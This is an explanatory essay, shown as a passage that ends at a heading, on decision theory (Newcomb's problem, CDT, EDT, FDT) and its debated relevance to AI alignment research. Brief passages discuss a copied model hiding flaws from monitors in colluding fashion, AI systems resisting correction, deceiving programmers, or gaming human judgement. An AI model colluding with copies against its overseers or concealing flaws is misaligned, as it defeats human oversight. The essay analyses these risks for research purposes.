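# Decision theory and AI alignment: the questions a safe system must answer and the ones considered dangerous to think about

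## What a decision theory is and where the main theories disagree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain of the results. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed it over the past century, mostly with people and firms in mind. More recently, it has drawn in AI alignment researchers, who try to build AI systems that reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if it does so capably.

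Some alignment researchers think their work depends on unfinished parts of decision theory. A few artificial puzzles show where the theory is unfinished. The best known involves two boxes of money.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a homely example of a decision problem: someone is going for a stroll and wonders whether to bring an umbrella. Her acts are bringing it and leaving it. The states are the features of the world she has no control over, here rain or no rain. Each act, combined with a state, produces an outcome: a very comfortable stroll (no umbrella, no rain), a comfortable one (umbrella, any weather) or a miserable wet one. She attaches a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities it might bring,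 weighted by probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Say the chance of rain is 40%, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 0 to her. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Bringing it is worth 7 whether or not it rains, so she should bring it.

Utilities can be inferred from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and can choose either a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities, even if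 they never calculate it.

The chance of rain is the same whether or not she brings the umbrella. Decision theorists disagree about cases where the agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world but does not cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already studied her, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

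| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news. She uses the probability of each outcome given that she chooses the act, and treats dollars as utility:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

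Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let *p* be her probability that the million is already in the box. Her choice cannot change *p*, so one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so she takes both. Because the predictor is usually right, she usually leaves with $1,000, while the EDT agent usually leaves with $1,000,000.

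The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss for the two theories to disagree. If its accuracy is *r*, the EDT agent values taking one box at *r* × $1,000,000 and taking both at (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is worth more when 2,000,000 × *r* exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when *r* is above 50.05%.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds a defence of CDT on this point. He argues that someone could actually run a Newcomb experiment with a predictor that uses ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and answers. He also states conditions that most versions leave implicit: the participant has ample time to think after the boxes are filled, plays only once and so has no reputation to protect, and knows nothing about herself that changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Neal holds that in this setting she should clearly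 take both boxes. But he thinks a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, the person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may then determine what goes in the box, so a CDT agent takes only one.

### Three readings of "if"

A third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), comes from alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

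All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. To see where they differ, write the formula with outcomes *o* in place of states, and a hooked arrow for "if I do *a*, then *o* results":

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

The utilities are common ground. Only the probability changes from theory to theory, where *x* is whatever the agent has observed:

- EDT: P(*o* | Act = *a*, *x*)
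- CDT: P(*o* | do(Act = *a*), *x*)
- FDT: P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

The EDT agent conditions on her act as she would on any other evidence, so she updates her beliefs about everything correlated with it. The CDT agent uses the "do" operation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. She sets the act directly in her model of the world, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The FDT agent applies the same operation to the output of the function she is computing, and recalculates whatever depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

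Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Anyone who imagined one of them giving a different correct answer would have to imagine the same of the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. An accurate predictor's prediction is linked to the agent's choice in the same way as the two calculators' answers are linked. When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she therefore imagines a predictor who foresaw it. Like the EDT agent, she calculates $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. The same reasoning leads her to cooperate with an exact copy of herself.

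The three formulas give the same answer in most everyday decisions, because conditioning on an act and intervening on it are equivalent when everything that correlates with the act is an effect of it. The theories disagree only in two kinds of problem. In Newcomb-like problems, the choice is evidence of what a predictor or a similar agent has done. In the other kind, a common cause influences both the choice and something the agent cares about.

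### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT disagree in a case where smoking and cancer have a common cause. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. The cancer affects 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. The CDT agent smokes, since refraining would not remove a lesion, and the FDT agent smokes too. The simple EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. In the extreme case where all smokers and no abstainers have the lesion, her expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking.

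The FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so would be the same whatever her decision procedure output. She can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke, a combination that earlier writers had thought inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a thought experiment about contracts, in which the two problems differ even by causal standards. A CDT agent who is offered a binding contract to take one box, well ahead of time, will sign it because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. She will decline a binding contract never to smoke, because signing has no effect on the lesion.

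The case counts against simple EDT, but how much it damages more sophisticated versions is less clear. A reflective EDT agent might notice that she craves a cigarette. Once she knows this, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she smokes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Its drawback, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a footnote, is that an EDT agent who smokes for this reason also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that the defence works under suitable models of deliberation, so that sophisticated EDT agrees with CDT.

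### Choosing before looking

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent first takes in what she has observed and then picks the best act for the situation she is in. This makes her do badly in some other puzzles. In a case due to Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent has any reason to pay. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An FDT agent would pay on arrival, so she can promise honestly and gets the lift.

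In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she knows it. Paying now would cost her $100 and bring her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. An updateless agent instead chooses by policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. The updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she made her present observation, so she pays the $100.

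FDT is updateless in this sense. In the formulas, EDT and CDT condition on the observation *x*, which rules out every world in which the coin fell heads. FDT uses *x* only as an input to the function whose output the agent is choosing, so the heads worlds keep their weight in the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies. In either version, the FDT agent never needs to bind herself in advance, because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act. This is harder to sustain when several agents are each trying to settle their policies first.

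### What philosophers think, and the case against FDT

Philosophers have not converged on any of this. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020. In 2009, 31.4% of 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 21.3% toward one, according to *Preliminary Survey results*. The other 47.4% were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or of some other view. The 2020 survey, which was broader, found 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one, according to *Survey Results*. Those percentages are not comparable with the 2009 figures because they leave out 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Counting all 1,785 respondents, as the 2009 figures do, gives 23.4% and 18.7%.

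Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The sample is small, but the margin is wide, so one-boxers in alignment research disagree with most specialists.

The usual defence of two-boxing is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A predictor could also enrich people who choose by a silly rule, such as taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make the rule wise. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair only if it pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays for the choice itself, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. This is a good reply, but it does not address the causal theorist's main point, which is that the agent in front of a full box would still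 be $1,000 richer for taking both.

Two philosophers have pressed that point against FDT. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it holds a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long gone, planted the bomb because it predicted she would take the right-hand box. It would have planted no bomb if it had predicted the left. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT still recommends the left-hand box, so an agent who follows it burns to death. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), describes a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.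 If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them, even though he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

The reply is to compare the two dispositions before the prediction is made. An agent disposed to go left dies once in a trillion trillion encounters and otherwise pays nothing, while one disposed to go right pays $100 almost every time. Unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, the disposition to go left is better. MacAskill's readers can accept this arithmetic and still object, since the agent looking at the bomb knows that she is in the one bad case. FDT does well if a theory of rational choice is meant to assess dispositions, but if it is meant to assess the act in front of the agent, given all she knows, burning to death to save $100 is absurd. Someone who designs an AI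 agent is choosing its dispositions, and so has a reason to assess them in advance. Schwarz replies that a designer could leave CDT as it is and build an agent who pays the driver because she cares about other people.

Both stories depend on FDT's refusal to update on what the agent sees. An agent could keep FDT's calculator reasoning and still update. She would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the box is opaque, and avoid a bomb she can see.

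MacAskill also objects that most predictors would not run anything like the agent's reasoning. They would rely on her past behaviour or where she grew up. The link between prediction and choice would then be statistical, as in the lesion case, and by FDT's own standard the agent should take both boxes. If he is right, FDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes in Neal's realistic experiments and one box when his predictor simulates the agent. They would still disagree about a predictor that reasons accurately about an agent without simulating her. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function, since the answer can depend on how one interprets their symbols.

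Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. An FDT agent has to evaluate logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. Their formula works only when someone supplies a map of what depends on what, and they describe working out that map from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is a reason to hope that a method can be found, but it does not provide one.

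### Attributing a theory to a trained system

Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well. They don't write any of the three formulas, or any other rule for choosing under uncertainty, into its code, so the claim that the model "follows EDT" needs interpreting.

Decision theorists already interpret such claims about people in two ways. One view, popular among economists, is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. The other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as the majority view among philosophers, is that preferences are judgements that explain choices. Applied to a trained system, the first view implies that "it follows EDT" means only that the system picks what an EDT agent would pick over some range of problems. On the second view, it also means that something inside the system evaluates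 each option by treating it as evidence, and showing that would require studying the system's internal workings.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show which decision theory an agent follows. All three theories recommend the same choices in ordinary problems, so those choices can't distinguish between them. Taking one box rules out CDT in its textbook form but fits both EDT and FDT. Smoking in the lesion case fits CDT, FDT and an EDT agent who has noticed her craving. An EDT agent's choices also depend on what she believes about herself. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, she cannot evaluate the alternative, and takes both. A language model's training text probably includes discussions of Newcomb's problem, so a fluent argument for one box may be recall, and may predict little about what the model does when a real counterpart has modelled it. The model may also take one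 box under one wording and two under another, in which case no single decision theory describes it.

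## The argument that alignment needs decision theory

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made decision theory one of the main topics of the research agenda of MIRI, an AI safety organisation. They wrote years before language models became the leading AI systems, and no developer writes a decision theory into a language model, but people still argue about the case they made.

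People who argue that alignment needs decision theory often conflate three claims. The first is that puzzles such as Newcomb's problem expose gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and that closing those gaps would help engineers build aligned systems. The second is that an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could cause a catastrophe even if it had good goals. The third and most demanding is that researchers must solve decision theory before anyone builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds. A researcher can accept the first claim without accepting the third.

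### Understanding what good reasoning is

Soares and Fallenstein begin with the limits of testing. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts of the board that seemed relevant. They conclude that good behaviour in tests is not enough for a system that could do catastrophic harm. Its designers should also be able to state exactly what problem they want it to solve and explain why it solves that problem. Theorists can work on stating the problem now, although they can't explain why a system solves it until that system exists.

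Soares and Fallenstein compare this with the history of chess programs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, while nothing about a chess position forces the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers who know the ideal know what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar ideal for decisions in general. The obvious candidate lists the available actions, works out what would happen after each one, and picks the best. But a deterministic program will only ever take one of those actions, so working out what would happen after the others requires the missing account of logical counterfactuals.

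*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes a 2018 statement by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, on why MIRI studies decision theory. Bensinger said that counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are gaps in our best understanding of high-quality reasoning. He denied that MIRI aimed to make future AI systems follow a decision theory. He compared the work to probability theory. Someone who didn't know probability theory could use trial and error to build a machine that reasons about probabilities, as evolution did with humans. But they would struggle to tell which designs were promising, predict how a design would behave, or trace a failure to its cause.

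This argument needs four premises. Current decision theories must have real gaps. Advanced AI systems must do the kind of reasoning those gaps affect. Engineers who understand that reasoning must be able to prevent failures that trial and error would miss. Finally, the theory must apply to the systems developers build.

The gaps are real, since even FDT's inventors concede that it lacks an account of logical counterfactuals. Advanced systems will also probably have to reason about actions they don't take, because any planner does this. One sceptic, in a discussion of MIRI's work, doubted that this calls for a better decision theory. On this view, when CDT and EDT disagree, a designer should stop talking about decisions and compare programs from the outside, noting which does better under which conditions. That works for someone with a short list of programs and an agreed set of conditions,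 but it doesn't tell a planning system how to compare its own options. MacAskill's bomb case also shows that people can agree on how well each disposition does and still disagree about which is rational.

Soares defends the premise about prevention with an example from ordinary software. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice looked minor, but it still causes security holes decades later. Soares thinks AI designers could make similar mistakes early on. But he also accepts that AI code need not be free of bugs, and that a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that doesn't work or one whose misalignment its developers can easily see. Testing can catch flaws of these kinds, so the case for theory depends on flaws that stay hidden until the system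 is in use.

### How exact the theory would have to be

Critics have concentrated on the last premise, that the theory will apply to real systems. How hard it is to satisfy depends on what the research has to deliver. Rice and Manheim sort the arguments for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that includes decision theory, into four kinds:

| Argument | What the research has to deliver | Main objection |
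|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that helps with safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | A clearer grasp of agency, with or without a finished theory | Other research also reduces confusion, and a loose theory may be no use to engineers |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
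| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same, with a higher bar to clear |

As Rice and Manheim define them, all the arguments except the one from incidental utility hold that this research matters more than other safety work and that alignment is impossible without it. They classify Bensinger's statement as a deconfusion argument, but it is milder than their definition. He said that designers who lack the theory would be flying blind to a greater extent, which leaves them some chance of success. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, came closer to the definition in 2018 when he called safety work "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused".

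Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build two or more levels of abstraction on it, and imprecise if they can build one at most. Their example of a precise theory is the economics some economists hoped for, in which individual preferences would explain markets, and markets would explain inflation and recessions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise. If he is right, they may provide good local analogies, but an engineer could not build a theory of trained networks on a theory of ideal agents and then use it to work out a particular design.

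The difference between specification and prediction has become more important as AI has developed. Precise specification requires a theory that covers at least one system, which designers could then build from it, while prediction requires a theory that covers every system, including those whose inner workings nobody understands. Today's developers train their models rather than build them from a theory of agency, so a precise specification would help only if some developer changed methods. A theory that predicted arbitrary agents would help with the models that already exist. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI researchers. Its one named defender, John Wentworth, worked on it independently.

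### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded MIRI. In 2017 he published an assessment of MIRI's agent design research. He agreed that existing theories, including CDT, are unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he estimated a roughly 25% chance that the research would apply to early advanced systems. He could find no case of anyone using a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system to fix a problem in a real one. He also suspected that any computationally feasible approximation would lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

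Dewey lowered the figure because few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of the papers, and the reviewers mostly saw little potential for the work to reduce the risks. Dewey arrived at about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, he put the chance at about 10%.

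Dewey's alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Dewey was about 75% confident that research along these lines was more promising than MIRI's. He admitted that his arguments for this were loose, and that early failures might not reveal every problem that matters later.

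Even so, he thought MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy. He attributed its lack of support among philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication, and he favoured funding enough of the agent design work to find out whether it was more useful than it looked. So someone can think FDT is good philosophy and still give the research that produced it a one in ten chance of helping engineers. The two organisations also argued about decision theory itself in a dialogue that Bensinger published as *MIRI/Open Philanthropy exchange on decision theory*.

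Soares replied that Dewey was judging theory by the wrong standard. Bayesian probability rarely supplies the design of a machine-learning system, but it helps researchers choose tools and tell whether they are making progress. Soares hoped that a good theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics would do the same. In a similar exchange around 2018, Shah said that MIRI's newer theories had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. Another researcher replied that classical decision theory, game theory and probability theory had helped people build AlphaGo's successor. Shah agreed that he would be wrong if MIRI's research came to have that sort of influence, but said this would surprise him if powerful AI arrived soon.

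Shah also answered the argument that the theory of ideal agents should describe capable ones. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer, so capable agents should come to resemble ideal ones. Shah accepted that a more capable system is more likely to behave as if it maximised some utility function. But the function need not be simple, and the system need not calculate expected utilities internally, so an engineer might learn very little from the resemblance.

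Events have mostly favoured the sceptics. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still trained neural networks, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower. A participant in a more recent discussion recalled that before large language models it had seemed more likely that general intelligence had a simple algorithmic core, and that decision theory was an obvious place to look for it. That was a sensible reason to start the research, but it is weaker now. The claim about understanding still holds in the form Soares gave it in his reply. Decision theory may help people ask better questions about AI systems, but nobody has yet shown that the answers improve a design.

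### When the decision procedure does the damage

Soares and Fallenstein warn that a smarter-than-human AI with an unsatisfactory method of reasoning about counterfactuals could systematically act in undesirable ways, even if it were otherwise aligned. They say that such methods, including the causal reasoning behind CDT, seem powerful enough to support a system that smart.

Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that its move cannot affect the copy's move, and that it gets more by defecting whether the copy cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). It defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two copies of a deterministic program in the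 same situation must make the same move, so the only possible results were 3 each or 1 each, and the agent chose the worse one.

The argument needs several more premises to get from this to a catastrophe. The system has to meet opponents that can predict it or that resemble it, and the payoffs must conflict. Two copies that care about the same results have no dilemma, so the example applies to copies that work for different clients. The stakes must be enormous, and nobody must correct the system in time. Soares and Fallenstein argue for the first premise when they say that practical agents will deal with others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them. Elsewhere in the agenda, they argue that a misaligned system smarter than any human could cause catastrophic damage and could resist its programmers' attempts to correct it. But in their example, the flawed decision procedure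 only earns a poor score in a game.

The proposed disasters involve threats and commitments. An AI might give up something of great value because it reasons that another agent has predicted whether it will yield. Or it might enter a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have committed to. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent that weighs consequences at every step gives in to any commitment it knows another agent has made, so it has a strong incentive to commit early and could do so before it has thought enough. In these scenarios, an AI with good goals could do great harm, but the agents are hypothetical, and no one has observed such a failure in a powerful system.

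A less exotic worry concerns supervision. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI ask one copy of a model to look for dangers in a plan that another copy wrote. An EDT agent might keep quiet about a flaw, because reporting it would be evidence that its copies will report flaws in its own plans. Researchers at Anthropic took this seriously enough to test language models on variants of Newcomb's problem, and found that two of them tended to take one box. This is weak evidence of how the models would behave as supervisors, since they may have been recalling answers from their training data. EDT would also weaken this safeguard only if the model already wanted something its developers don't, because a reviewer that shared their goals would have no reason to hide the flaw.

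Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory (a forerunner of FDT), has made a more modest case for studying such failures. In 2019 he said that decision theory research helps people understand how AI could fail through flawed decision procedures, including those an AI puts into another system. He did not rank this work above other safety research. He was explaining why the subject still interested him, although he was not optimistic that people could solve it definitively.

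Between 2011 and 2015, Dai argued several times that research in his own field, decision theory, might speed up AI capabilities more than alignment, and he once gave this as his reason for having stopped working on it. The trained systems that followed owe little to this research, which makes his objection less pressing for now but also counts against the research's usefulness.

A flawed decision procedure could therefore plausibly cause a catastrophe if an AI had great power, nobody could correct it, and it had to deal with agents able to predict it. Under those conditions, a mistake in the AI's decision procedure could do as much harm as a mistake in its goals. Few of the people who warn about these conditions have tried to estimate how likely they are.

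### Whether the theory has to come first

The claim about the deadline needs more support than either of the other claims. It holds only if developers can build a superintelligence without first solving decision theory, the resulting flaw would be catastrophic, and neither people nor the AI could repair it afterwards. It must also be unsafe to leave the problem to earlier, weaker AI systems.

Shah pointed out that the argument depends on developers being able to build powerful AI without first solving these foundational problems. If they could not, delaying the research would do little harm, since nobody could build anything dangerous until someone had finished it. The worry is that developers can succeed without the theory and then lose control. The premise that they can build powerful AI this way looks stronger than it once did, because they have already built very capable models without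 a solution.

Soares and Fallenstein give two reasons not to leave the problem to AI. First, a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot safely work on removing that incentive. It could work on computer vision, because almost any agent would want to see better. Second, people should understand a task before they delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Someone without the theory could only ask for good ways to revise one's confidence, and would not know whether that was the right question.

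But in their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein allow that early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the work, provided people can trust the research those systems produce. They want the insights needed for a minimal reliable system to come first. This is a much weaker requirement than solving decision theory completely before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Shah's proposal differs from theirs mainly in the order of the work. He expects the first powerful AI systems to be only somewhat more capable than people, and thinks ordinary machine-learning methods will be enough to make them safe. Those systems could then help with the foundations before anyone builds something much stronger. He finds it plausible that aligning a vastly superhuman system requires such foundations, but also plausible that it doesn't.

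In November 2021 Shah and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could give that kind of help. Yudkowsky held that any system, however narrow, that could do alignment research well enough to matter would be dangerous because of the power of the work itself. He also complained that "helping" was too vague a term. A very capable system might produce a complete method for building a safe superintelligence, but he expected that system to kill everyone. A weak one might help with literature reviews, which would be safe but make no real difference. Researchers might also use machine learning to translate a network's internal workings into human language. Yudkowsky expected people to try this but thought it would fall short, because discovering that a system plans to kill people doesn't show researchers how to make it stop.

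Shah said he meant that sort of translation, along with adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it to do better. He concluded that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was not about the usefulness of AI assistants. Yudkowsky thinks networks like today's are far harder to align than Shah does.

Yudkowsky's demand for concreteness is fair, but his dilemma is less persuasive for decision theory than for alignment as a whole. A system could propose a theorem about logical counterfactuals without being able to take over the world, and people can check its proof. It is harder to judge whether the theorem is about the right thing. Dai has warned that people can measure progress on philosophical problems only by their own judgement, and that gaming that judgement may be easier for an AI than making real progress. He says researchers who use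 language models to grade other models apparently run into a similar problem all the time. In Forethought's interview *could ai help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses the wider question of whether people must understand how philosophy works before they trust AI with it.

Critics also argue that the flaw could be repaired. One of them, who shared MIRI's view on almost every other point, put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if people built an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT. Defenders answer that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would not turn into an FDT agent, though whether its successor would still be unsafe is also disputed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an aligned superintelligence would help people solve one of the feared disasters before it mattered. This depends on the system thinking before it commits to anything, but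 agents in a commitment race are under pressure to commit first.

Dai also doubts that people can solve decision theory conclusively in the foreseeable future, so setting a deadline for it would be of little use. There is no formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and any proposed definition might itself contain one. Researchers could search an AI for flaws for years without being able to rule out more. He therefore does not expect them to be able to certify that a system is free of flaws, and thinks people will still need to make sure that a superintelligent AI can find and fix its own.

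### How much priority it deserves now

Dai later remarked that decision theory seemed to have become a central concern in AI safety by fluke. He credited Yudkowsky's influence and noted that the leading AI companies hardly mention the subject in their official publications. In the discussion that followed, others disagreed. One thought that many of these questions become obvious once people start thinking about digital minds and simulations. Another reported that the subject comes up fairly often among safety staff at those companies, who want to know whether copies of a model might collude against the people monitoring them.

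Dai replied that this concern was more peripheral than the one he remembered. The old worry was that unless people fully solved decision theory before building a superintelligence, the AI might give in to an acausal threat (one that rests on prediction, with no contact between the agents), lose a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs. One participant was surprised that such worries had ever been a top concern. They said this was an exotic failure compared with an AI takeover, and that a system able to modify itself might well fix the problem before anyone extorted it. Another thought that decision theory matters a great deal for the long-run future and bears on some of the earliest risks from power-seeking AI systems, but they had not yet explained their reasons publicly.

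These positions can be reconciled. A takeover could come first and make everything else irrelevant, which is a reason to put most effort into preventing one. If people avoid a takeover, the systems they then trust with large decisions will still use some decision procedure, and its flaws could last a long time. Neither position implies that anyone has to solve decision theory before the first powerful systems arrive.

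Dai now thinks decision theory is only indirectly relevant to alignment, because it shows how hard these problems are and how unlikely people are to get them right unless they pause AI development. The deadline for solving decision theory has become an argument for delaying AI, and that argument is only as strong as the premise that nobody could repair the flaw later. It still supports a narrower requirement. Before people give an AI powers they cannot take back, they need good reason to think it will avoid irreversible commitments while it or they are still wrong about how it should make decisions.

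## Research questions about an agent's own reasoning

Wei Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) lists philosophical problems that came up in his own thinking about alignment. Four are listed under decision theory: how to settle the standard debates, how to reason about logical counterfactuals, how agents should behave when they can read each other's source code, and how to reason about distant, hypothetical superintelligences that an AI cannot contact. Most of the problems fall outside decision theory, including ethics in an infinite universe, the fair distribution of AI's benefits, how an AI should combine its users' preferences, and what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

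Readers disagreed about what should come first. One would rather have philosophers work out what it means for a system to be an agent with goals. Another compared the decision theory questions to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, saying that the general answer will probably disappoint but work on parts of it can still be useful. Dai's similar list from November 2025, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes decision theory, as well as the interaction between bargaining and uncertainty about logic.

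Benson-Tilsen's draft *Desiderata for decision theory* goes into more detail, listing over two dozen properties that a good decision procedure should have. Benson-Tilsen also thinks it plausible that building aligned AI doesn't require a deeper theory, since human judgement might settle these questions well enough. Several of the properties matter only when other agents are present, but the questions below arise even for an agent that is alone, because it is part of the world it reasons about.

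### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, so he can work out what any series of button presses would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her choice is itself a fact about that world.

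Most theories of rational agency describe an agent that is separate from its environment. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody has an equally clear theory of an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about.

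Suppose Emmy knows her own source code well enough to predict what she will do. To compare her options as an EDT agent would, she needs the probability of a result *B* given an action *A*:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*)

If an agent is certain not to take an action, the probability of any outcome conditional on that action is 0/0. She needs another way to work out what would happen if she took it, which means evaluating a logical counterfactual.

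Soares and Fallenstein list some questions such an account would have to settle. If Emmy imagines her program giving a different output, she should presumably imagine an exact copy doing the same. But it isn't obvious what she should imagine about a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches hers only 98% of the time.

### The five-and-ten problem

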